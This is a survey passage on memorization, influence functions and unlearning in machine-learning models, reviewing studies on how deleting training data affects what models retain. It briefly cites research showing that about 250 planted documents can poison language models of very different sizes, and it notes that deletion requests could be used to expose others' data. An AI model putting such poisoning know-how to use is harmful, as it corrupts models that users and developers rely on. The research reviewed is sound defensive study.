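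Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, measured both scores and recitation. They further trained 1,000 copies of GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters, on random halves of a set of questions and answers. The set included 1,000 unique records and another 100 that each appeared in five versions, the original and four with one token of the answer changed. The score, here a reduction in prediction loss, averaged 1.41 for unique records and 0.50 for those with near-duplicates, so deleting one version of a near-duplicated record would on average remove less than deleting a unique record. But when a model was prompted with the question, its answers matched the true ones about five times better for the records with near-duplicates, by a standard measure of overlap. For unique records, the most influential training example, normally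 the record itself, had about nine times the influence of the next one. For records with near-duplicates the ratio was only 1.3, so a developer could use low ratios to find near-duplicates that a search for exact matches would miss.

A model can also recite a passage because it is easy to guess. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The murder was committed by" and ends with "John Doe". A model may produce the ending without having learned that sentence, since "John Doe" is a common placeholder name. The paper's test therefore divides the probability of the ending after its real beginning by its average probability after random beginnings from the training data. A high ratio means that the model associates the ending with that particular beginning. In the open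 models LLaMA and OPT, between 55% and 90% of the passages that earlier studies would have counted as memorized failed this test. So did about 40% of the passages in a public extraction challenge, although each occurs only once in the training data.

Tiwari and colleagues' test needs no retraining, so they compared it with actual deletion for 50 Wikipedia passages, retraining a separate model for each. The two measures had a correlation of 0.71, which is strong enough to show that many recited passages are simply common, but too weak to predict what deleting a given passage would do.

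### How much a model can store

A model can also store only a limited amount of information from all its training examples together. In *How much can language models memorize?*, Morris and colleagues (2025) distinguish unintended memorization, the information a model holds about its particular training set, from generalization, the information it holds about the process that generates such data. They measured total storage capacity by removing any possibility of generalization, and estimated it at about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models. They also trained hundreds of models, with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters, on datasets of increasing size. The models memorized until their capacity was full, after which unintended memorization declined and generalization began.

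At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a billion parameters can hold about 450 megabytes. If it trained on a billion documents, its capacity would average 3.6 bits per document, less than it takes to record one random letter of the alphabet. The model could therefore store almost nothing unique to most of the documents, although it could still store a great deal from a few.

Other set-ups give different figures. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar procedure with random labels and found about 0.78 bits per parameter in its own family of models. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) measured factual knowledge, such as the capital of a country, and found 2 bits per parameter. The argument about averages holds for any of these figures.

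### The privacy onion effect

An example's score depends on the rest of the training set, so deleting other examples can change it. Suppose a dataset contains two very similar photographs of a rare bird. Each has a score near 0 because a model can learn the label from the other. If a developer deletes one, the other's score rises to nearly 1.

Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) showed in *The Privacy Onion Effect* that this happens on a large scale. They measured each image's exposure to membership inference, an attack meant to determine whether a given example was in a model's training set. The attack compares the model's confidence with that of other models trained with and without the example, so exposure is closely related to memorization but not identical to it. Using 200,000 small models, they ranked the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, deleted the 5,000 most exposed and retrained.

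Before the deletion, the attack correctly identified 1.5% of all the training images at a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000. It identified only 0.1% of the 45,000 less exposed images, and Carlini and colleagues expected the same figure after the deletion. Instead the figure rose to 0.6%, so some images that had been safe were now exposed.

The researchers ruled out several other explanations. Repeating the measurements gave almost the same ranking, so noise was not the cause. The smaller dataset was not the cause either, since deleting 5,000 random images, or the 5,000 safest, did not have this effect. Adding 5,000 unrelated, randomly labelled images did not reverse the effect, as it should have if the deletion had simply freed capacity to memorize other images. The effect also persisted after they removed duplicates.

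The effect depended on which images were deleted. Carlini and colleagues took the ten images whose exposure had grown the most, leaving out any with duplicates. Deleting 5,000 images had raised the attack's success on these ten from 0.42 to 0.80, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. Deleting only the 25 most influential images for each target produced more than half of that increase. For ten randomly chosen targets, the same procedure raised the attack's success by just 0.08. The effect is therefore local, and it is strongest for images that are somewhat unusual but had a few even more unusual neighbours.

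This means that one person's deletion request can compromise someone else's privacy, and an attacker could request deletions to expose a chosen target. It also makes knowledge harder to remove. Two documents that state the same rare fact can each have a low memorization score, and the model retains the fact until both are deleted. A developer who deletes only the highest-scoring documents, expecting to remove whatever depends on rare sources, may therefore leave such facts in place. The developer would have to measure the scores again after each round of deletion, or score groups of documents together.

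### Memorization and the difficulty of unlearning

Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, tested whether memorization affects how well approximate unlearning methods work. They sorted the training images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 by memorization score and formed three deleted sets of 3,000 images each, with the lowest scores, the highest scores and scores closest to 0.5. They then compared each updated model with the retrained model by the formula

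(1 − gap on deleted images) × (1 − gap on retained images) × (1 − gap on new images),

where a gap is the difference in accuracy between the two models. Gaps of 10, 2 and 2 percentage points, for example, give 0.90 × 0.98 × 0.98, or about 0.86. A perfect match gives 1.

Most methods did best on the images with low memorization scores and worst on those with high scores. On the low-scoring set, even the original model, with no unlearning, came close to the retrained one. This follows from the definition of memorization. If the original model almost always labels an image correctly and the image's score is near 0, the retrained model must almost always label it correctly too. The definition applies to deleting one image, whereas Zhao and colleagues deleted 3,000 at once. But these were typical images, and the retrained model's accuracy on them remained high, evidently because the other 47,000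 included enough similar ones.

Methods that train the model to mislabel the deleted images showed the opposite pattern. They came closer to the retrained model than other methods did on images with high scores, because the retrained model also gets many of those images wrong. But they pushed accuracy on images with low scores well below the retrained model's, so they removed knowledge that the retrained model still has.

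Zhao and colleagues used these differences to improve unlearning. For a mixed deleted set from CIFAR-10, they left the original model unchanged for images with low memorization scores, continued training on the retained data to unlearn the middle group, and used a relabelling method for images with high scores. This scored 0.965 on their measure, compared with 0.849 for the best of the four methods they applied to the whole set. Splitting the set at random usually worsened the results. A substitute for the memorization score, based on the model's confidence, took less computation and gave similar gains.

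In these results, "easy" means only that a method can readily match the retrained model. A set with low memorization is easy because deleting it removes almost nothing from the model. Deleting these examples is therefore the least likely to make the model lose the knowledge. Zhao and colleagues studied only image classifiers, but the argument follows from the definition of memorization and applies to any model.

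They also found that unlearning became harder when the model represented the deleted and retained images in similar ways. An update meant to remove one image then also changes the model's output on similar images, including ones the developer wants to keep. This overlap was fairly high in all three memorization groups, so it appears to make unlearning harder separately from memorization.

### Unlearning without the retained data

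Several unlearning methods for language models use only the trained model and the documents to be removed. Gradient ascent, for instance, reverses the usual training step to make the deleted text less probable. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) proves that no method using only these two inputs can match retraining in every case.

A simple case is a program that learns a threshold on the number line. Examples below some unknown point are negative and those above it are positive, and the program outputs the smallest positive example it has seen. Suppose the smallest positive examples are 10 and 11 in one dataset, and 10 and 90 in another. Both datasets produce the same model, a threshold of 10. If 10 is deleted, retraining gives 11 for the first dataset and 90 for the second. An unlearning procedure that receives only the model and the deleted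 example has the same input in both cases, so it can't give the right output for both.

The general theorem covers N datasets that produce the same model but, after the same deletion, lead to retrained models that are far apart. The procedure's single distribution of outputs has to give some probability to all N possibilities. If its outputs are precise enough to be useful, the tolerance ε must be at least about log N, in a version of the definition that measures closeness by Rényi divergence. With 1,000 such datasets, ε would be at least about 6.9, far looser than the 0.1 in the earlier examples. Radić and colleagues showed that no finite tolerance works for all datasets and requests when the model is a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier.

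A model can avoid the problem by storing more about its training data. Radić and colleagues, like Brown and colleagues, measure this by the number of bits a model reveals about its training set, which is a different quantity from Feldman's score. For example, with 1,000 training examples whose values range up to 1,024,000, drawn from the data distribution in the proof, the ordinary threshold model carries log₂(1,024), or 10 bits, of information about its training set. To also support the exact deletion of up to 100 examples without access to the rest, it needs at least 100 times as many, or 1,000 bits. In another of their constructions, an ordinary regression model's coefficients are all zero and reveal nothing about the data, but supporting the deletion of even one example requires storing an amount of information that grows with the size of the dataset.

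Developers can also store the information outside the model by keeping the retained data or saving the model at several points in training, as the sharding method of Bourtoule and colleagues does. The theorem concerns guarantees that hold for every possible dataset, so gradient ascent and similar methods may still match retraining in particular cases, such as when the deleted documents had little effect. Nobody has yet calculated these bounds for a modern language model. Large models memorize more than the simple learners in the proofs, but Radić and colleagues leave open whether an unlearning method could use what these models memorize.

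## Knowledge that many documents carry

Two documents that state the same rare fact can each have a memorization score near zero, and many of the facts that language models know appear in far more documents than that. A toy model shows how this affects deletion. Suppose that k training documents state a fact, that each one teaches it to the model with a chance of 0.3, and that these chances are independent. The model misses the fact only if every document fails to teach it, so

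P(model knows the fact) = 1 − 0.7^k.

With 20 documents, the chance that the model learns the fact is 0.999. Deleting one document and retraining lowers it by about 0.0003, too little to detect with any affordable number of training runs. Deleting ten still leaves a chance of 0.97, and deleting nineteen leaves 0.30. If a developer deletes 95% of 1,000 documents, 50 remain, and the retrained model fails to learn the fact about twice in a hundred million runs. Two documents still give a chance of 0.51, so the developer has to get down to one before the model is more likely to miss the fact than to learn it. That requires finding 95% of the documents if there are 20, and 99.9% if there are 1,000.

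### Why influences do not add up

Group influence is the effect of adding or removing a set of documents together, just as influence is the effect of adding or removing one. In the toy model, each of the 20 documents has an influence of about 0.0003, and these add up to 0.007. The group influence of all 20 is 0.999, roughly 150 times that sum.

Measuring each document's effect by adding it to a training set that lacks the other 19 leads to the opposite error, an overestimate of their combined effect. The first document added raises the chance by 0.30, and 20 times 0.30 is 6, which is impossible for a probability. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) describes this overestimate for near-duplicates, where each looks highly influential on its own but adding both has about the same effect as adding one. *Simfluence* (2023) explains that two redundant examples together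 contain less information than the sum of what each contains.

*When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (Bai and Zhi, 2026) studies an extreme case in which the dataset consists of groups of interchangeable examples and a model needs only one example from each group. If every group has at least two members, removing any single example changes nothing, so each example has an influence of exactly zero, although together they supply everything the model knows. An alternative score, Data Shapley, averages an example's contribution over all the orders in which a developer could add the examples, which splits the credit evenly within a group. In the toy model, each document would get a score of about 0.05, and the scores would add up to the full 0.999. But these scores would still mislead a developer, because ten documents would appear to carry half the knowledge, while deleting them would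 lower the total by only 0.03.

A score also depends on how much other data is missing when someone measures it. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) trained many networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10. For each test image, they fitted a formula that predicts the network's output by adding up the weights of the training images in the subset. Their example is a typical picture of a plane against a blue sky. Large subsets nearly always include enough similar pictures, so the output hardly varies and no single picture gets much weight, even if the group's combined effect is large. Smaller subsets sometimes lack the whole group, and the formula then spreads the effect across the weights of its members.

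In the toy model, if each of the other 19 documents is present with probability α, the average influence of the remaining one is 0.3 × (1 − 0.3α)^19. This is 0.0003 when all the others are present (α = 1), 0.014 when α = 0.5, and 0.17 when α = 0.1.

Adding up scores can still work well for some purposes. Ilyas and colleagues used weights estimated from random halves of CIFAR-10 to predict the effect of removing between 10 and 1,280 chosen images, and the predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the results of retraining. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested the influence function, an estimate that needs less computation. It calculates what would happen if an example counted very slightly less in training, then extrapolates linearly to removing it altogether. On five datasets, they removed groups of related examples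 that made up between 0.25% and 25% of the training data and retrained simple linear classifiers. The summed estimates ranked the groups almost correctly, with rank correlations of about 0.9 or higher, but usually understated the effect.

The toy model shows how this understatement can happen. Its curve is almost flat at 20 documents and steep near zero, so a straight line that follows its slope at 20 misses the drop. Koh and colleagues constructed cases in which the ranking is poor, and could not fully explain why it was good on real data. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, proved that choosing the individually most influential examples can miss the most influential set, even in linear regression. A developer looking for documents to delete would do better to recalculate the scores after each round of deletions, as the privacy onion effect also suggests.

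### How recall depends on the number of mentions

Real models learn less reliably than the toy model. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model from 2022 with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. To match the 25%, the toy model's chance per document would have to be about 0.03 instead of 0.3, but it would then predict almost 100% accuracy at 1,000 documents. BLOOM's accuracy rose by only about 10 percentage points, on average, each time the number of documents increased tenfold. If deletion reversed this effect, removing 90% of a fact's mentions would lower accuracy by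 about 10 points.

The count is crude, which may explain part of the slow rise. When Kandpal and colleagues checked 300 of the documents by hand, only 33% contained enough to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. People who could see the background text did best on the rare questions, so those questions were not simply harder. The counts also correlated closely across five large text collections (rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97), so a fact that is common in one collection is usually common in the others. Deleting a single source such as Wikipedia will therefore often leave plenty of other mentions.

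To test whether the documents caused the accuracy, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web pages. They then deleted every document relevant to any of several hundred questions, which removed about 30% of the collection, and trained a second model on the rest. Accuracy fell sharply on questions with many relevant documents and barely changed on questions with few.

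The original model had already answered the rare questions poorly, so deletion could lower its accuracy on them only a little. This result therefore doesn't contradict the idea that deletion removes the most when an example is rare. The model had also made only one pass through its training data, whereas Feldman's theory describes what the most accurate possible learner would memorize. Deleting every mention of several hundred trivia answers required removing nearly a third of the training data, much of it unrelated to the questions.

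In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) controlled the number of mentions directly. They trained open models with 1 or 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens, and inserted book passages, invented biographies, test questions and other texts into the training data. For most types of text, they chose at random whether each one would appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Comparing texts with 16 copies to texts with 256 therefore shows roughly what deleting 94% of the copies would do.

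Such a deletion would often have achieved little for the biographies. With 16 copies, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller corpus was already nearly 100% accurate at filling in a missing detail when the prompt included most of the rest of the biography. It was much less accurate when the prompt gave only the person's name.

Other results look more like a threshold. Four copies of a Wikipedia passage made this model measurably better at predicting the text, but a difference in word-for-word recitation appeared only at 16 copies. If recitation required at least 16 copies and a passage had 20, a developer would have to delete five to end recitation but wouldn't need to find the other 15, which the toy model doesn't allow. But the threshold depends on the test. On three sets of test questions, a single copy raised accuracy, so a model that can no longer recite a text may still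 have learned from it.

Memorization also depended on the size of the training corpus and on when the copies appeared during training. Wei and colleagues found that the same number of copies produced weaker memorization on nearly every task when the corpus was five times larger, an effect they call dilution. The finished model had not memorized the texts when they were inserted only during the first quarter of training, but inserting them only during the last quarter led to more memorization than spreading them throughout.

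Wei and colleagues also trained models on reworded versions of each biography instead of exact copies. When there were many mentions, the larger of these models was better at giving personal details from a name alone than the model trained on exact copies. Removing duplicates therefore doesn't solve redundancy, since a model can learn a fact from many different wordings at least as well as from exact copies.

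The effect of mentions in a training corpus may depend on their absolute number rather than their share of the text. The evidence comes from research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents to make a model misbehave. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 planted documents had a similar effect on models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

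A difference in design may explain much of the disagreement. Wei and colleagues showed dilution by enlarging the corpus while keeping the model the same size. Souly and colleagues enlarged both together. Wei and colleagues also found that larger models need fewer copies to memorize a text, so the increase in model size may have offset the dilution. Souly and colleagues' planted documents also taught an unusual behaviour that ordinary text does little to contradict, so their result may not carry over to ordinary facts. Still, developers usually enlarge models and corpora together, so the percentage of documents a filter catches could be misleading. A filter that catches 99% leaves 10 documents out of 1,000, but 10,000 out of a million.

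### Deleting whole groups of examples

Ilyas and colleagues used their weights to estimate how many training images a developer must delete before a model misclassifies a particular test image. For each of 300 test images from CIFAR-10, they removed the training images with the largest weights, retrained, and estimated the smallest number of deletions that would make the retrained models misclassify the test image on average. For about half the test images, that number was at most 250, or 0.5% of the training set. For a fifth of them, it was below 40. Retraining confirmed the estimates for over 90% of the 300 test images. The true minimum may be lower, because a better search could find smaller sets.

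These numbers are small because each set was chosen to make the model mislabel one test image. Deleting 250 random images would rarely cause that error, and a model that mislabels one unusual plane still recognizes most other planes. For the other half of the test images, the estimated number of deletions needed was more than 250.

Text classifiers vary just as widely. *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed* (2023) describes a search for training examples whose removal would reverse a prediction. The search found such a set for about 80% of movie reviews but only about 10% of essays. The sets often contained tens of examples, and in one case a single example was enough.

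Language models allow a more direct test, because researchers can look for the sentences that state a given fact. In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) built a benchmark from sentences labelled with the facts they express. In *TRAK*, Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) used it to compare three ways of choosing what to delete. They took 50 facts that mT5, a small language model, got right only after further training on these sentences. They deleted either all the examples labelled as stating the facts, the closest matches found by a standard keyword search (BM25), or the examples that their own method, TRAK, ranked as most influential. TRAK estimates influence from gradients, the directions in which training examples push the model's parameters.

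Deleting the examples chosen with TRAK lowered accuracy by 34%, while deleting every example that stated the facts lowered it by only 12% and deleting the keyword matches lowered it by 10%. Park and colleagues suggest several reasons why deleting the stated facts had less effect. Some of the labels marking which examples state a fact may be wrong, since Akyürek and colleagues produced them partly by machine. The model may also combine statements, for instance that the largest pyramid is in Giza and that Giza is in Egypt, to reach an answer that neither gives alone. And it may learn from patterns in wording, so that a sentence calling a person from Bulgaria "Bulgarian" helps it call a person from Korea "Korean".

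Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, reran the test with a better control, measuring every drop in accuracy against models retrained on the full data. Even with no deletions, these models got only about 86% of the 50 facts right, because training involves chance. The original comparison had treated the starting accuracy as 100% and so counted this shortfall as damage from deletion. Yu and colleagues removed 11,522 of about 1.56 million training examples each time, matching the number labelled as stating the 50 facts.

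| Examples removed | Share of the stating examples removed | Drop on the 50 facts (points) | Drop on other facts of the same kind (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that state the facts | 100% | 9 | 1.1 |
| Keyword search (BM25) | 76% | 15 | 2.4 |
| TRAK, original score | 13% | 8 | 4.2 |
| TRAK, corrected score | 24% | 40 | 11.7 |
| EK-FAC, corrected score | 28% | 46 | 13.9 |

Yu and colleagues corrected TRAK's score for a side effect of the usual training loss, which multiplies the gradient for each token by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If the model is 99% sure of an answer, the gradient shrinks to a hundredth. Models are often surest of facts that many documents repeat, so the documents that teach those facts can look unimportant. With the factor removed, deleting the examples TRAK chose damaged the model's knowledge of the 50 facts five times as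 much. With the original score, it did no more damage than deleting the examples that state the facts, so the large gap that Park and colleagues reported reappeared only after the correction. Yu and colleagues had also run TRAK on one model instead of ten, which may have weakened it.

The main result did reappear, as the retrained models still gave the right answer for roughly 77% of the facts with every labelled statement gone. The most damaging deletions left most of those statements in place. They also made the models worse at recalling other facts of the same kind, such as other people's birthplaces when the question was about a birthplace. Yu and colleagues conclude that some of the removed examples teach a model how to answer a type of question, not just one particular answer.

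The 77% probably overstates what would survive a complete deletion. Both teams deleted examples only from the later stage of training, and mT5 had already trained on a huge number of web pages, which probably stated many of the same facts. The later training may have taught the model to give answers it had already partly learned. Deleting documents only from the later stage is therefore a weak way to remove a fact, even if the search finds every relevant document there.

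Redundancy also makes the relevant documents harder to find. In a separate test, Yu and colleagues taught a model invented facts. As the number of documents stating each fact rose from 1 to 50, the share of them that TRAK found fell from about 90% to below 10%. Keyword search found nearly all of them, but each invented fact had distinctive words to search for. Real facts often lack such words, and a document can state a real fact without using any of the expected terms.

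### Copies and fragments in the retained data

Some of the surviving documents are slightly altered copies of deleted ones. News sites, for example, often republish the same agency report with small changes. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) tested 200 such articles on 128 language models, using a membership inference attack. The attack was almost always right when the training data contained no near-copies of an article, but when it did, the attack often identified the article as training data although the model had not been trained on it. This also happened with copies different enough to pass a common filter for duplicates, but much less with paraphrases that shared little of the wording. If a developer deletes an article but leaves a near-copy, an auditor using this attack could therefore wrongly conclude that the article was not deleted.

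Other fragments survive inside documents about something else. For example, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI removed non-English web pages from the training data of GPT-2, a language model it released that year. A language detector later found about 10 megabytes of French in the remaining 40 gigabytes, or 0.025% of the text. Some of it consisted of quotations in English pages, occasionally with a translation beside them.

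GPT-2 could still translate a little. On a standard 0-to-100 measure of overlap with human translations, it scored 11.5 from French into English and 5 from English into French. The best system of the time that had learned without matched translations scored 33.5 from French into English, and such systems typically used about 500 times as much French text. GPT-2's translations into French were slightly worse than replacing each word using a bilingual dictionary. It did better into English because it could already write good English and had to capture only roughly what the French meant.

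The filter thus removed most of the model's ability to write French but left some ability to read it. Ten megabytes is a tiny share of the training data, but it contains well over a million words. A filter that accepts or rejects whole pages can't remove the French from a mostly English page without losing the English too, which is one reason to filter individual tokens instead.

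## Factual recall and reasoning draw on different training data

A developer who wants to remove a fact from a model, such as the year a library opened, can search the training set for sentences that state it. This kind of search doesn't work for the ability to solve an equation, because many documents show the method with different numbers and none is the only source. Deleting data should remove an ability more easily if the ability depends on a few identifiable documents than if it depends slightly on a great many.

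To tell which abilities rely on memorized content and which on generalized knowledge, researchers need to estimate each document's influence on the model. Feldman and Zhang did this for photographs by training thousands of models on random subsets of the data, but that takes too much computation for a model with billions of parameters. Researchers have instead estimated influence from a single trained model, mostly with influence functions.

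### How influence functions work

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) applied influence functions, an older statistical technique, to machine learning. The technique estimates how a model's output would change if one training text counted slightly more in training.

Training looks for the parameters θ* that minimize the average loss, a measure of prediction error, over all N training texts. Giving z a little extra weight moves that minimum. The gradient ∇L(z) shows which changes to the parameters would raise the loss on z fastest, so the opposite changes fit z better. But they may also make the model worse at predicting the other texts. The Hessian, H, is a table of second derivatives that records how steeply the average loss rises in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse allows a large step where the other texts hardly constrain the parameters and only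 a small one where they constrain them tightly. The last step is to work out how this shift changes an output f, such as the log-probability of an answer:

influence of z on f = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*).

Deleting z changes its weight by −1/N, so the predicted change in f is the influence divided by −N.

For example, suppose a one-parameter model estimates the average of 100 numbers, and that average is 10. The loss on each number is half the squared error. For a number equal to 30, the gradient is 10 − 30 = −20 and H is 1, so its influence on the estimate is 20. The formula predicts that deleting the number will lower the estimate by 0.20. The other 99 numbers average 9.798, so the true drop is 0.202.

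The formula assumes that training has reached a single best setting of the parameters, but a large neural network has many equally good settings, and developers usually stop training before reaching any of them. The 2017 paper found that the formula's estimates closely matched the results of actual retraining for small models trained on handwritten digits. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) found that the estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deep ones.

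*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) showed that for neural networks, the formula approximates the proximal Bregman response function better than it approximates the effect of retraining without z. This function is the effect of adjusting the finished model to fit z better or worse, with a penalty for changing its other outputs or moving its parameters far. Retraining without z can have a different effect because the new model may learn the same content from other documents. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests, partly because a change in a language model's parameters does not necessarily correspond to a change in its behaviour.

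### Influence in models with billions of parameters

For a model with 52 billion parameters, H would have 52 billion rows and 52 billion columns. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, made the calculation feasible with EK-FAC, an approximation that treats each layer separately. They applied it to four models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters, far larger than any earlier study had used. In most experiments they scanned at least 10 million passages of 512 tokens, only part of the training data.

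In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the prompt. With millions of passages in total, that 1% still includes tens of thousands. No single passage dominated. Few scored above 0.1, the score at which adding another copy of the passage would make the model's response about 10% more probable. Grosse and colleagues concluded that the models had learned these responses from many passages together.

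By contrast, when a prompt began a famous quotation, such as the Gettysburg Address or the first line of *Anna Karenina*, the 100 most influential passages all contained nearly the same text. Simple facts also tended to have recognizable sources. For a question about how economists measure inflation, the top 100 passages often included the answer, the Consumer Price Index, regardless of the model's size.

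For other prompts, the influential passages became more abstract as models grew. When the prompt was a word problem about a girl who sells clips to her friends, a highly influential passage for the smallest model came from a lawsuit about the clips that hold up an elevator. For the largest model, the top passage solved a trigonometry problem and the next one calculated averages. English passages also had almost no influence on the smallest model's responses to Korean and Turkish translations of a prompt, but considerably more on the largest model's. A keyword search would find the elevator lawsuit but miss the trigonometry problem, so it is a worse guide to what to delete from a larger model's training data.

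Word order had a surprisingly strong effect. A passage had significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the response. A document that states a fact can therefore have almost no influence on the model's answer when a question asks for that fact in the reverse order.

Grosse and colleagues tested their estimates on models of up to 810 million parameters, comparing them with the proximal Bregman response function rather than with the results of retraining. The estimates therefore describe small adjustments to a finished model.

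### Documents that teach a procedure

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used the same technique to compare factual questions with reasoning questions on two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For each model, they wrote 40 questions of each type and scored 5 million documents (about 2.5 billion tokens) sampled from the pretraining data. The reasoning questions covered two-step arithmetic for the smaller model, linear equations for the larger one, and the slope of a line for both.

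A document that influenced one slope question usually influenced the others to a similar degree, even though the questions used different numbers. Documents' influence scores also correlated between questions within most of the other reasoning tasks. They did not correlate for most pairs of factual questions, so each fact depended on its own set of documents. Superficial similarity explains only part of the correlation between reasoning questions, since control questions that looked alike but required no reasoning mostly showed no correlation.

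Ruis and colleagues then looked for the answers in the 500 most influential documents for each question. They found answers to 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one, which was asked more obscure questions. For reasoning questions, the figures were 7.4% and 0%, even though the sample did contain relevant answers outside the top 500. A search of part of the sample found intermediate results, such as 7 − 4 = 3, in those lower-ranked documents for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions.

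The influential documents for reasoning questions often showed how to do the calculation. Documents that gave the slope formula, in mathematics or code, were among the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. The same 18 documents kept recurring for the smaller model, and the same 8 for the larger. Deleting these would presumably leave many similar documents in the full training set, and Ruis and colleagues did not test whether removing such documents would affect the models' ability to calculate slopes.

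The evidence is mixed on whether facts have more concentrated sources than reasoning. Individual documents had less influence on reasoning answers than on factual ones, relative to the amount of information in the answer. But for the larger model, the top documents held a slightly greater share of the total influence for reasoning questions. Ruis and colleagues suggest this may be because a model needs to see a fact many times to memorize it, though they also say the difference could be noise. There is better evidence that questions using the same procedure share sources more than factual questions do. Deleting the sources of a procedure should therefore affect every question that uses it, while deleting the sources of one fact should leave most other facts intact.

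Another possible explanation for these results is that reasoning depends on a few very rare documents. A sample of 2.5 billion tokens could easily have missed them, and the documents that Ruis and colleagues ranked highly would then be relatively unimportant. They consider this unlikely because the documents they found were clearly relevant, and simple subtraction and multiplication are not rare skills.

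### Evidence from word frequencies

*Generalization v.s. Memorization* (Wang, Antoniades and colleagues, 2024) tested the same contrast. The researchers matched phrases in a question with related phrases in its answer, then counted how often each pair occurs in the same document in the Pile, the 207-billion-token dataset used to train the Pythia models. If a model gives higher probabilities to pairs that are more frequent in the data, its output follows the statistics of its training set.

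On trivia questions, the rank correlation between frequency and probability was above 0.35 and rose with model size. On the more knowledge-based subjects in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, it was above 0.25 but fell as models grew. Wang and colleagues found no significant correlation for translation or for GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Larger models' translations also contained more phrase pairs that appear nowhere in the Pile.

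The mathematics result is weak evidence about reasoning, because the Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the GSM8K problems. In translation, the models' word choices did not follow the frequencies in the training data, but translations were better for languages with more matching phrase pairs in that data. Deleting the documents that contain those pairs might therefore still damage translation. The study measures how closely outputs copy the statistics of the data, not how much the ability depends on the data.

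### Removing memorization from the weights

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, split the weights of OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, into separate directions. They ranked these directions by curvature, which is how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction. A direction that many texts use has high curvature on average. A direction used for only one memorized passage strongly affects the loss on that passage but has little effect on other text, so its average curvature is low. The researchers removed the low-curvature directions from three of the model's 32 layers and tested the edited model.

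| Task | Share of original performance that remained |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

Accuracy fell more on factual recall than on logic, and it fell most on rare facts. Accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78%, while accuracy on the largest cities of countries changed by only a few points. This fits Feldman's theory that models have to memorize what is rare.

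Arithmetic is hard to classify as either memory or reasoning. In one problem, the original and edited models both correctly worked out that three flocks had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but the edited model then gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Its score on a difficult mathematics exam fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its score on the computer science part of the same exam stayed at about 26%. Merullo and colleagues could not tell whether the model had memorized its sums or calculated them with a precise mechanism that few other tasks use.

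The two findings are compatible, even though Ruis and colleagues classed arithmetic as reasoning. The edited model failed only at the addition. It could still identify which numbers to add, which is the sort of skill a model learns from documents about procedures.

An edit to the weights also can't show how many documents taught an ability. Sums such as 20 + 80 appear in many documents, so this edit could easily damage arithmetic even if removing the ability by deleting training data would be almost impossible. Either method may remove a fact that few documents mention, such as the name of a small company's chief executive.

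### Testing the pattern by deleting data

None of these studies deleted pretraining documents and retrained the model. *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) explains that repeatedly retraining language models costs so much that researchers often judge attribution methods by their performance in applications such as data selection. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of actually changing the data.

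Ruis and colleagues checked their method on a smaller scale by deleting examples used in fine-tuning (further training on a specific task) of a 7-billion-parameter model. On a reading test that involves counting and subtraction, deleting the 2,000 most influential of 8,000 examples lowered accuracy to 38%, compared with 57% after deleting 2,000 at random. The method did identify examples that mattered, but fine-tuning on 8,000 examples is a much easier case than pretraining.

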